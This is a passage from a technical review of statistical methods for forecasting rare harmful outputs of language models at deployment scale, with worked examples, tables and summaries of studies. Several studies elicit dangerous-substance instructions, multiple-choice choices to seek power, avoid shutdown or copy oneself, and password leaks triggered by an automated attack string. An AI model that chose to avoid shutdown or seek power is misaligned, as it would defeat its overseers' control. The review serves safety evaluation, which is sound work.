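The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. In a deployment of n queries, the riskiest query should be near the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

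Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

For example, suppose that a is −2 and b is −11. In a test of 1,000 queries, log n is 6.91, so Q is (6.91 − 11)/2 = −2.05 and p is exp(−exp(2.05)), or about 0.0004. In a deployment of a million queries, log n is 13.82, Q is 1.41 and p is 0.78, so the worst query is forecast to work most of the time.

The table compares this line with one that has a slope of −4 and gives the same worst query at 1,000.

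| Queries | Worst query's p, slope −2 | Worst query's p, slope −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

Each tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by about 3.2 (the square root of ten) if the slope is −2, but by only 1.8 if it is −4. An evaluator who looked only at the riskiest test query would not see this difference.

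Q(n) is not an upper limit. In a large deployment, the riskiest query exceeds it about 63% of the time.

The straight line assumes that the tail of the scores falls off exponentially, which corresponds to a shape parameter of zero in the road studies. Jones and colleagues justify this assumption partly by comparing a search through more queries for the worst one to giving a language model more training, which lowers its error in a regular way. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

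### Forecasts checked against larger sets

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for instructions on making or handling 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit those instructions. The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, p was the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence or its key word.

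The second set of tests concerned misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The questions stayed the same, but the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) varied across about 100,000 versions for fields such as sales and medicine.

The comparison method, called log-normal, fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

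| Forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The line did better on every row, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of these forecasts (72%) were within a factor of ten, but some of the rest were far off. The average error was smaller in larger tests. It was usually around 2 orders of magnitude with 100 queries and between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000, depending on the size of the deployment.

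The errors for misaligned actions were small partly because the probabilities were much larger, which limits how large the errors can be on a logarithmic scale. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test has raised the probability of the misaligned choice above 50%. In those cases, the average error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method.

The normal curve also underestimated the worst dangerous-substance query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line, and underestimating is the more dangerous error. Most of the scores used to fit the curve come from ordinary queries, which may be only weakly related to the tail.

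A smaller experiment is closer to what an outside evaluator could do. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The forecast's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of 3. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases in which the worst query's rate rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment.

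These models date from 2024, and the tests measured single answers, not runs of an agent with tools. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that a forecast from ten scores is sensitive to which queries are in the test, that they give no error bars, and that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model. The deployments were also small enough to test directly, so nobody has checked the forecasts at millions or billions of queries.

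*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) later made a similar forecast for unseen queries, using 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. It put 30% of the 7,725 queries in the evaluation set and 70% in the deployment set, so the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. If the split was over individual paraphrases, almost every request had at least one paraphrase in the evaluation set, so the test cannot show how accurate the forecast would be when a deployment contains a kind of request that the evaluation lacks.

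### Why the forecast is usually too high

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) split the forecast's error into three main parts, plus a remainder that is small when the tail is smooth. They first titled their paper *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* and later renamed it *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

The rank term is present even if the tail is perfectly straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds. But on a straight tail, that score is on average at a level that only about one query in 1,800 exceeds. The top scores are therefore higher than their assigned ranks imply, and the line fitted through them predicts scores that rise too quickly with the number of queries. Fitting ranks to scores instead of scores to ranks increases the error.

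With ten scores, a straight tail and a deployment 20 times the size of the test, the forecast on average matches the worst query expected in a deployment 2.8 times larger than the real one. This factor rises to 4.6 when the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, and to about 9.6 when it is 1,000 times the size. The forecasts therefore tend to be too high, which is the cautious direction and helps explain why those of Jones and colleagues were too low only about a third of the time.

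The bias is small compared with the noise. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the error for ten scores from 44 test queries and a deployment of 891. Even when the tail is straight, the typical (root-mean-square) error is equivalent to misjudging the deployment size by a factor of about 25. They derive corrections that remove the bias exactly. One is to read the line at 2.1 in 891 instead of 1 in 891, which reduces the factor to about 15. No forecast that uses only the ten scores, and shifts and scales with them, can reduce it below about 10.

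The curvature term appears when the tail bends. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than a straight line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. Fitting a straight line fixes the shape parameter at zero, which avoids the noise of estimating it but leaves an error when the tail has a different shape. Schwarzer and Niekum found that, in real chatbot conversations, the tail's shape varied widely with the risk being scored and the size of the test.

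### A failure mode missing from the test

The third part of the error comes from a missed failure mode, and it makes the forecast too low. Suppose that a rare kind of query almost always breaks the model, that the test has 1,000 queries, and that the deployment has 100,000. If the evaluator should expect three such queries in the deployment, the expected number in the test is 0.03. For a mode that makes up a share ε of queries, the chance that m test queries contain none is

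(1 − ε)^m ≈ exp(−mε) = exp(−0.03) = 97%

The deployment contains at least one such query 95% of the time. In about 92% of cases, then, the mode is absent from the test but present in the deployment. The ten highest test scores in those cases all come from ordinary queries, so the line through them describes ordinary queries rather than the mode, even if it is perfectly straight.

This error equals the gap between the riskiest query of the rare kind and the riskiest ordinary one, so it has no fixed limit. In one example from Schwarzer and Niekum, a model had to keep a password secret. Three deployment prompts had leak probabilities above 10%, the highest being 38%, and the forecast was too low by 10.1 orders of magnitude. That split of the prompts gave a larger error than 199 of 200 random splits, but the typical error for that password across the 200 was 5.3 orders of magnitude.

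A larger test would help, but to have a 95% chance of including a mode expected to occur three times in the deployment, it must be about as large as the deployment. A test of only 299 runs gave the same chance of finding the invoice agent's 1% currency fault.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly divide a set of tasks at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set, fit the line to the test set, and measure how far its forecasts are from the actual deployment scores. They then adjust the model to reduce the squared error, which they call the forecastability loss. A restriction called the improving-only mask blocks adjustments that would raise a task's risk score, although risks can still rise indirectly because all tasks share the same model.

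The language experiment uses Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, whose instructions contain a one-word password and an order never to reveal it. The risk is the probability that the first word of the reply is the password. Each password had 935 prompts for training and 935 for evaluation. Only three prompts in each set belonged to the rare failure mode, which uses a string of text, found by automated search, that makes the model leak the password. When 935 prompts are split into a test set of 44 and a deployment set of 891, the test set contains none of the three about 87% of the time. The model was trained on 33 passwords and evaluated on 7 others.

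Two alternatives served as comparisons. Direct training lowered the leak probability on the same prompts without using the forecast. Calibration left the model unchanged and corrected the forecasts with a formula fitted to the training passwords.

Both kinds of training reduced the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. Forecastability training also cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, or about 75 with calibration added, while calibration alone cut it by a factor of less than 20. The original figures for direct training, about 16 without calibration and 6 with it, are unsuitable for comparison because they came from a mistake in how Schwarzer and Niekum assigned ranks to the scores, which the two acknowledge in the later version.

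Direct training damaged the model's other behaviour more than forecastability training did. Of 16 ordinary prompts, the original model answered 15 normally, the models with forecastability training answered 14 to 16, and the models with direct training answered 0 to 9. By a standard measure, direct training also shifted the model's word probabilities about 149 times as far as forecastability training did at the start of an ordinary reply, but only 1.8 times as far at the point where the password could leak.

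In the other experiment, which uses no language model, a program moves through an eight-by-eight grid and has ten steps to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the maps are full of traps and the rest have none. A test of 96 maps includes no trap maps about 86% of the time, while a deployment of 1,920 maps includes about three. The risk score is regret, which is how far the program falls short of the best possible result. The table compares each method with the original program.

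| Method | Average return | Worst regret | Cut in squared forecast error | The same, with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | unchanged | unchanged | – | 6 times |
| Direct training | 1.18 times | divided by 2.6 | 15 times | 26 times |
| Forecastability training | 1.27 times | divided by 3.5 | 14 times | 52 times |

Before calibration, the forecasts were just as accurate with direct training as with forecastability training. The advantage of forecastability training in this experiment was that its remaining errors were regular enough for a simple formula to correct.

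Both experiments gave the model examples of the rare failure during training. The evaluation used new passwords but the same kinds of attack. Developers cannot train on a failure mode they do not know about, and this method gives no reason to expect the forecast to cover one missing from the training set. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that their rare modes are artificial and their models small. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, the methods ranked in the same order, but the benefit was smaller.

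### Is a predictable tail a safer one?

Schwarzer and Niekum show that a model can become predictable by becoming worse. They use a simpler version of the password game and train without the improving-only mask. The table lists the leak probabilities calculated from their scores for one password.

| | Forecast for the worst prompt | Actual worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35% | 93% |
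| After training | 97.8% | 98.3% |

The forecast became almost exact because the model now leaked so readily that the worst prompt's leak rate could be predicted from ordinary prompts. An evaluator who ranked the two models by forecast error would choose the second, even though its worst prompt leaks more often.

With the mask, both the worst risks and the forecast error fell, but much of the drop in error came from the drop in risk. Training lowered the leak probabilities and squeezed them closer together, and scores that are close together are easier to predict. In a later experiment on a harder set of password prompts, the squared error fell by a factor of 185. After Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for the squeezing, however, the error was five times as large as before training. They treat the adjustment as a diagnostic and note that other reasonable adjustments would give other values.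 The result still suggests that training made the tail lower and narrower but not straighter.

They also tried to straighten the tail while changing the model as little as possible. This reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 on the password prompts and 3.2 on toxic prompts from real chatbot conversations. According to the same diagnostic, most of this gain did not depend on squeezing. The risk of the worst prompt fell roughly 400-fold for the password prompts and 50-fold for the toxic prompts. But in each of the 40 held-out sets of toxic prompts, at least one prompt became riskier, in one case by a factor of about ten.

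Forecast accuracy is therefore separate from the level of risk. An evaluator should rank safeguards by their level of risk and use accuracy to judge how much to trust the ranking. If a developer has trained one of the safeguards for predictability, the evaluator should also test it on kinds of attack left out of the training, because the training was meant to produce a straight tail on familiar attacks.

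### When two lines cross

The forecast ranking of two safeguards can change with the size of the deployment. Suppose safeguard C has the line from the worked example, with a slope of −2 and an intercept of −11, and safeguard D has a line with a slope of −4 and an intercept of −13.

| Queries | Worst query's p under C | Worst query's p under D |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 8.7% | 7.6% |
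| 100,000 | 46% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 78% | 44% |

In a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query under D is more than 20 times as likely to succeed as the worst under C. Two lines with different slopes give the same worst query when

log n = (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)/(a₂ − a₁)

For C and D this is 9, which corresponds to about 8,100 queries. C has the safer worst query in deployments smaller than that, and D does in larger ones. Comparing their minimum margins in a test of 1,000 queries would favour C, which is correct for a deployment of 1,000 queries but wrong for one of a million.

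The worst query matters most when people can reuse it, for example when someone posts a successful attack online and thousands of others copy it. If each query is independent and the model answers it once, the chance of at least one harmful output in n queries is

1 − (1 − p̄)^n

where p̄ is the average elicitation probability over all queries. The safeguard with the lower average is then safer at every deployment size, so this ranking never changes. If the lines for C and D hold for all queries, the averages are 3.3 in 100,000 for C and 5.4 in 100,000 for D. C therefore produces fewer harmful outputs in total, even in a deployment of a million queries where its worst query is far more dangerous. This is a ranking reversal in which both statistics are correct, and the evaluator has to decide which harm matters.

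The average is hard to measure directly because, like the number of incidents, it depends mostly on rare queries. Under C, more than 99% of harmful outputs come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, so the average over a test of 1,000 queries would usually be much too low.

Jones and colleagues tested whether their forecasts can identify the better of two options at a given scale, although they compared attackers and not safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku each wrote queries meant to draw out dangerous information, and the researchers forecast which model would find the more effective query on a fixed budget. Sonnet's queries cost 10 to 100 times as much as Haiku's. In one example, Sonnet's most effective query was better than Haiku's when both wrote the same number, and it improved faster as that number grew. But Haiku did better with ten times as many queries, as forecast.

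Across 223 combinations of test size, budget and price, the forecast made the right choice 63% of the time, only slightly better than the 54% achieved by always picking the model that won more often. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

The constructed example gives a similar result. Suppose an evaluator tests C and D on 1,000 separate queries each, keeps the ten highest scores for each, and forecasts the worst query in a million. Both tails are perfectly straight, and the worst queries differ greatly, at 78% and 44%. Even with the best unbiased forecast for straight tails, which is less noisy than the fitted line, the evaluator would rank the two correctly only about three times in four.

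The rank term does little harm to this comparison if both tests are the same size. When the tails are straight, it raises both forecasts as if the deployment were a few times larger. On average, this changes their order only near the crossing, where it makes them switch too early. If the tests differed in size, the rank term would inflate the two forecasts by different amounts.

An evaluator using these forecasts should therefore choose the deployment size and the kind of harm before looking at the scores, and give both safeguards the same number of test queries. The typical error with ten scores is a factor of about 25, even on a straight tail. If the lines cross within that factor of the planned size, the forecast gives little reason to prefer either safeguard.

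## Tail fits from small samples: a toxicity study and a simulation result

In the road studies, each encounter contributed only its closest call to the fitted curve. An evaluator with one margin per run can instead use a method called peaks over threshold, which fits a curve only to the margins below a chosen threshold. A study of toxic text and a set of simulations suggest that this method needs far more than a few hundred runs.

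### Fitting a curve to the runs beyond a threshold

A run with a margin below the threshold u is an exceedance, and its excess y is how far its margin falls below the threshold. If the evaluator of the invoice-paying agent sets the threshold at $6,000, a run with a margin of $4,000 has an excess of $2,000, and an incident is a run with an excess of $6,000 or more.

For most common distributions, if the threshold is far enough into the tail, the excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

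P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how widely the excesses spread, and the shape ξ has the same meaning as in the crash estimates. With a negative ξ, no excess can be larger than −σ/ξ, and with a ξ of zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). The estimated incident probability is

share of runs below the threshold × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

With unlimited runs, this works well for the constructed safeguards A and B. A tenth of A's margins are below 6.16 (in thousands of dollars). The generalised Pareto curve with the same mean and variance as A's excesses has a shape of −0.16 and a scale of 1.65, so the estimate is

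0.1 × (1 − 0.16 × 6.16/1.65)^(1/0.16) ≈ 0.00034

or 3.4 in 10,000, close to the true 4.3 in 10,000. B's curve has the same shape and half the scale, and it ends at a margin of about 1. The estimate for B is therefore zero, compared with a true probability of 5 in 100 million, and the two safeguards are in the right order.

If the threshold is too far into the tail, few runs remain to fit, and if it is too close to the centre, ordinary runs distort the curve. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways of choosing it and suggest a minimum of about 20 exceedances for any fit. They also note that normal data have a shape of zero in theory but approach it so slowly that real fits give a negative shape, as happened with A.

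The same compromise affects tail averages. When the worst share contains too few observations to average reliably, an analyst can fit a curve to the data beyond a less extreme threshold and calculate the CVaR from that curve. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) derives a correction that reduces the bias from a low threshold, so the fit can use more of the data. The method applies only to heavy tails, those with a positive shape parameter.

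### How precisely a few exceedances fix the shape

The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. With n exceedances, the standard error of the shape is about

(1 + ξ)/√n

Here n counts only the runs beyond the threshold. An evaluator with 100 runs and a threshold at the worst tenth has only 10 such runs, so if the shape is zero, the standard error of its estimate is 0.32. The 95% interval would run from about −0.6 to +0.6, which includes both tails with a hard limit and very heavy ones.

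The formula assumes a large sample, and small samples bring further problems. *Analytical Conjugate Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions* cites a 1987 finding by Hosking and Wallis that the fitting procedure sometimes fails to reach an answer when there are few exceedances or the shape is negative. Even when it does, the answer can be inaccurate if exceedances are few. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) also notes that small-sample estimates may be unstable when the shape is negative, as it was for A and B.

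The errors also tend to make a safeguard look safer than it is. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, simulated fits to between 20 and 50 exceedances and found that the shape estimates were typically too low. The scale estimates were too high, which partly compensates, but a curve extended far beyond the data still tends to underestimate the extremes, and therefore the probability of an incident.

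Their paper describes an extrapolation from rainfall records that was badly wrong. In December 1999, about 911 mm of rain fell over three days in the Venezuelan state of Vargas, and the resulting landslides and debris flows killed an estimated 30,000 people. A curve fitted to the yearly maximum rainfall up to 1998 implied that such an event would happen about once in 18 million years. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates.

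### A difference that fell from 0.28 to 0.009

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether the shape of the tail reveals differences between language models that simpler statistics miss. Two models could have the same average toxicity and the same average over their worst tenth of answers, yet differ in how quickly even more toxic answers become rare. Zhou used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that models continue, and Detoxify, a program that scores each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1.

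In a pilot, Zhou added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside one model, Qwen2.5-3B, using 2,000 prompts at each of four noise levels. The threshold was the 95th percentile, so 100 values exceeded it at each level.

| Noise level | Average toxicity | Average of worst tenth | Shape | 95% interval for the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0027 | 0.021 | 0.69 | 0.24 to 1.00 |
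| 0.05 | 0.0027 | 0.021 | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.0022 | 0.016 | 0.97 | 0.65 to 1.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.0028 | 0.022 | 0.90 | 0.51 to 1.24 |

When Zhou compared no noise with a noise level of 0.25 using 30,000 prompts per condition, the shapes were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. In an earlier comparison, the shape had risen by 0.28 with noise, which by itself would suggest that noise makes extreme toxicity much more likely.

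The pilot's standard errors were already a reason to doubt its result. They were (1 + 0.69)/√100 = 0.17 without noise and (1 + 0.97)/√100 = 0.20 with it, which gives a standard error of √(0.17² + 0.20²) = 0.26 for the difference. The difference of 0.28 was therefore only about 1.1 standard errors. If noise had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 27% of the time.

Chance is an even better explanation because the pair was picked as the most striking of four conditions. If the four samples were independent and had the same true shape, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates would average about 0.38. The pilot's largest gap was smaller than that.

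Zhou checked the fits with the Anderson–Darling goodness-of-fit test, which did not detect the problem. The test measures how far the data depart from the fitted curve and gives extra weight to the tails. All four pilot fits passed easily, with p-values between 0.61 and 0.86. But with 100 exceedances, curves with quite different shapes can all fit well, so a good fit does not mean the shape is estimated precisely.

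Even the larger sample, with 1,500 exceedances per condition, gives a standard error of 0.07 for the difference. That is small enough to rule out a true difference of 0.28 but not one of 0.10, the smallest that Zhou considered worth reporting.

### Toxicity scores that cannot exceed 1

All the shapes in the pilot were strongly positive. A generalised Pareto curve with a positive shape has no upper limit, but Detoxify's toxicity scores cannot exceed 1. When Zhou tested four models on 30,000 prompts each, the shapes at the 95th percentile ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, but three of the four fits now failed the Anderson–Darling test.

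Raising the threshold to the 99th percentile changed Mistral-Nemo's estimated tail shape from 1.21, a very heavy tail, to −1.01, a tail with an abrupt end. Of its scores above that threshold, 14% were above 0.9 and 9% were above 0.95. Detoxify gives many very different toxic texts nearly the same score, just under 1, and this clustering affects the fitted curve.

Zhou's remedy was the logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the scale near both ends. A score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, so the scores no longer pile up against a limit. After the transform, all four fits at the 99th percentile passed the test.

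| Model | Shape on the original scale, 95th percentile | Shape after the transform, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 |

Zhou concludes that the true tails are light and only appeared heavy because scores cannot exceed 1. The pile-up of scores near 1 explains the shape estimate of −1.01, but it should lower the estimate, so it does not explain the positive estimates at the 95th percentile. Those more likely arise because most scores are tiny while a few are hundreds of times larger, which looks like a heavy tail until the scores approach 1.

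The transform would also have reduced the shape of a truly heavy tail. For small scores, the logit is almost the same as the logarithm, and taking logarithms turns a generalised Pareto tail with a positive shape into one with a shape near zero. Part of the change in the table therefore comes from the choice of scale. However, "score above 0.9" and "logit above 2.2" are the same event, so they have the same probability. An evaluator should choose a scale on which the curve fits and compare the probabilities of harm, not the shapes.

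*Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) handles scores with an upper limit differently. It estimates how a search system tested on a small sample of documents would perform on a much larger collection. Because its similarity scores can't exceed a fixed maximum, the fitting method excludes positive values of the shape parameter in advance.

A transform cannot fix every bad fit. Zhou also scored the same answers by how improbable their wording was under another language model. These scores have no upper limit, yet the generalised Pareto curve failed the test for every model. The extreme answers included computer code, website boilerplate and stray formatting, so the tail mixed several unrelated kinds of text. If different faults caused an agent's smallest margins, those margins could be a similar mixture, and a single curve might not describe any of the faults well.

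### One positive result among five thresholds

With the transformed scores, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. One pair, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, seemed to differ at the 97th percentile, where their shape estimates were 0.139 apart and the 95% intervals did not overlap. No pair seemed to differ at the other four thresholds.

This time the evaluator would have seen no warning in the standard error. With 900 exceedances per model at the 97th percentile, the standard error of the difference is about 0.044, and 0.139 is more than three times that. But the formula assumes that the curve is correct beyond the chosen threshold. It leaves out the error from choosing a bad threshold and from reporting the best of thirty comparisons.

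If the excesses beyond one threshold follow a generalised Pareto distribution, the excesses beyond any higher threshold follow one with the same shape but a different scale. The estimated shape should therefore stay roughly constant as the threshold rises. But over a wider range of thresholds, Qwen's shape estimates varied with a standard deviation of 0.168, larger than the supposed difference between the models.

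Zhou rejects the result because Qwen's shape parameter changed by more than 0.05 when the threshold moved two percentage points from the 97th percentile. A change that large in either direction is enough for rejection. The published values at the 97th and 99th percentiles differ by only 0.012, so the larger change must have occurred at the 95th.

The final estimate can be stable even when the estimated shape is not. In their review, Belzile and Davison fitted curves to summer rainfall in Padova at many thresholds. The maximum-likelihood shape varied considerably, but the estimated 100-year rainfall stayed almost constant because changes in shape and scale largely offset each other. An evaluator should therefore repeat the check on the estimated incident probability as well as on the shape.

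### Five checks and the data they require

Zhou fixed a set of checks before the 30,000-prompt runs. Two models qualify for a comparison of shapes only if they meet all five.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Similar average toxicity | 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.10 on the logit scale |
| Similar average of the worst tenth | 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.20 on the logit scale |
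| Enough data | At least 500 exceedances for each model |
| Good fit | Anderson–Darling p-value above 0.05 for each model |
| Stable shape | Changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentage points either way |

The shapes of a qualifying pair count as different only if their 95% intervals do not overlap and the shapes differ by more than 0.10. Zhou included the two checks on averages to learn what shape adds when simpler statistics agree. An evaluator who only wants to rank safeguards could drop those two checks and keep the others.

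The number of exceedances needed to detect a difference Δ between two shapes follows from the standard error, with the same 5% test and 80% power as in the comparison of incident rates:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)²/Δ²

| True difference in shape | Exceedances per model, if shapes are near zero | Prompts per model, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
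| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

The number of exceedances needed grows with the shape parameter. At a shape of 0.9, about the value in the untransformed data, detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 5,700 exceedances. The minimum of 500 in the list of checks is also too low to detect a difference that small, because 500 exceedances are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.18 or more.

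Zhou tested the final criteria on artificial data with known shapes, 80 times for each setting. With no true difference, at most 4% of comparisons passed. With a true difference of 0.15, 79% passed at 1,000 exceedances and 90% at 1,500. With a true difference of exactly 0.10, no more than about 46% passed, because the estimated difference falls below the 0.10 minimum about half the time, however much data there is.

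For the real models, Zhou presents the final comparison at the 99th percentile. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough in both averages. Their tail shapes differed by 0.095, just under the minimum difference, and their intervals overlapped. But the top 1% of 30,000 answers is 300 exceedances, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500. The stability check also can't be run at the 99th percentile, because it would need a threshold at the 101st.

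The standard error is about 0.08, so an estimated difference of 0.095 is compatible with a true difference of zero or of 0.2. Zhou therefore reports finding no effect in the one suitable pair, but doesn't claim this proves that no effect exists. No real comparison has yet passed all the checks, so it is also unknown how well the checks would recognise a genuine difference in model outputs.

### Counting, a known distribution and a fitted tail

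Evaluators can use a tail fit to compare tail shapes, but more often they want to estimate the probability of harm. Ahn and colleagues calculated how many observations it takes to estimate a small probability p to within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence.

Estimating an incident's probability p by counting takes roughly 480/p observations, or 480 million when p is one in a million. It takes that many because the accuracy of a count depends on how many incidents it includes, and 480 million observations would include only about 480.

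If the evaluator knows the family of distributions, every observation helps to estimate its parameters. Suppose the amounts are exponential with unknown rate λ, so that the probability p of exceeding x is exp(−λx). When p is one in a million, λx is 13.8, so a 1% error in λ causes an error of about 14% in p. The evaluator therefore needs a very precise estimate of λ, but the required number of observations grows only with the square of log(1/p). Ahn and colleagues found the same growth for a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance and, to their surprise, for a simple Pareto distribution, despite its heavy tail.

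The table compares counting with two methods that use a known curve. The exponential column uses the paper's formula, which guarantees the accuracy but requires more data than the paper's simulations needed. The last column comes from a separate calculation, which uses the standard large-sample formula for maximum likelihood and assumes that all the data follow a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 0.5.

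| True probability | Counting | Exponential, family known | Generalised Pareto, exactly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48,000 | 17,000 | 19,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.8 million | 68,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in a million | 480 million | 150,000 | 430,000 |

Ahn and colleagues got a very different result for the generalised Pareto distribution. In their simulations, which also used a shape of 0.5, counting gave better estimates than the fitted curve for probabilities of about one in a million or larger. They estimated the shape with a version of Hill's estimator rather than maximum likelihood. This estimator averages the logarithms of the largest observations relative to a cut-off. They then calculated the scale from the average of the data.

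Hill's estimator works only for positive shapes, and adding a constant to all the data changes its result. Even on perfect generalised Pareto data, it is biased, and the bias shrinks only as the cut-off moves further into the tail, where there are fewer observations. According to the paper's formula, the required sample grows with the fourth power of log(1/p) when the shape is 0.5. Maximum likelihood should need about a thousandth as many observations as counting, so much of the fitted curve's disadvantage in this experiment may come from Hill's estimator.

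A second experiment is more worrying because the generalised Pareto curve was only approximately right, as it would be in practice. The data came from a different heavy-tailed distribution, and Ahn and colleagues fitted the curve beyond many thresholds. Even with more than a billion samples, no threshold gave an estimate within 10% of the true probability, which was about one in a million. Counting would have reached that accuracy with about half as many samples. The paper summarises this experiment without giving the error at each threshold, and the fits used the same type of estimator, so it is unclear how much a better estimator would help.

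Ahn and colleagues conclude that counting may be preferable for probabilities as low as 1 in a million. Their experiments suggest that counting may be the most reliable choice for probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, where they say researchers often use extreme value theory.

### When counting is not an option

That conclusion assumes that the evaluator can do enough runs to count incidents. With far fewer than 1/p runs, the evaluator will usually see no incidents and can report only the zero-count bound, which is 0.3% for 1,000 runs. A tail fit produces an estimate from 1,000 runs, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it would be accurate, so neither method supports a point estimate with so few runs.

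A ranking also doesn't require 10% accuracy. Counting takes only about 8/p observations to estimate a probability p within a factor of two, though that is still 8 million when p is one in a million. If one safeguard is thousands of times as dangerous as another, as A is compared with B, even an estimate that is off by a factor of ten could rank them correctly.

In another respect, the standard is too weak. Ahn and colleagues point out that a 5% chance of a bad estimate is far larger than a risk of one in a million. A very cautious evaluator who treated a bad estimate as certain harm would get a total risk of just over 5%, almost regardless of the estimate. Reducing the chance of a bad estimate to one in a million takes only about four times as many observations.

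The results for fitted curves also concern heavy tails. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) finds that estimating the same small probability takes more data when the tail is heavy than when it is light. An evaluator whose margins have a light tail may therefore need fewer runs than Ahn and colleagues' experiments imply, but first needs some reason to believe the tail is light.

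A better estimator could not remove the need for such assumptions. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) considers the probability that the next observation will exceed all previous ones. It proves that no estimator can learn this probability to a fixed relative accuracy for all distributions. An analyst has to assume that the tail is regular in some way, and a small sample provides little evidence for or against that assumption.

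### Ranking by the shape alone

*Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* (Ahn and Kim, 2025) ranks alternatives by the shape parameters of their tails, since a ranking does not require exact probabilities. If all the tails are heavy, the alternative with the smallest shape parameter is the least likely to cause sufficiently extreme harm. The method estimates each shape parameter with an estimator related to Hill's and gives more samples to the alternatives that are hardest to tell apart.

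In simulations with ten alternatives, Ahn and Kim's method found the safest one more often than counting did. Part of the advantage arises because they record a tie as a wrong choice, and counting produces a tie when the harm is so extreme that every count is zero. Their method still chose better than counting could in those cases, and an evaluator whose records show no harmful events is in the same situation.

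The method starts with 100 samples of each alternative, and its theoretical guarantees apply to large samples. If two alternatives share the smallest shape, comparing shapes picks the wrong one at least half the time, even with unlimited data. Ahn and Kim's improved version avoids this by also using the 90th percentile of the losses to estimate the probability of harm. But they say the approach does not work for light tails, which rules it out for A and B. Both have normal margins and therefore the same shape, so comparing their shapes would do no better than chance.

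### Thirty to 200 runs per safeguard

A typical small evaluation leaves very few runs beyond the threshold used to fit the tail. The figures in the table are for a threshold that the worst tenth of runs exceed and a shape parameter near zero.

| Runs per safeguard | Exceedances | Standard error of the shape | Difference in shape detectable with 80% power | Zero-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
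| 30 | 3 | 0.58 | 2.3 | 9.5% |
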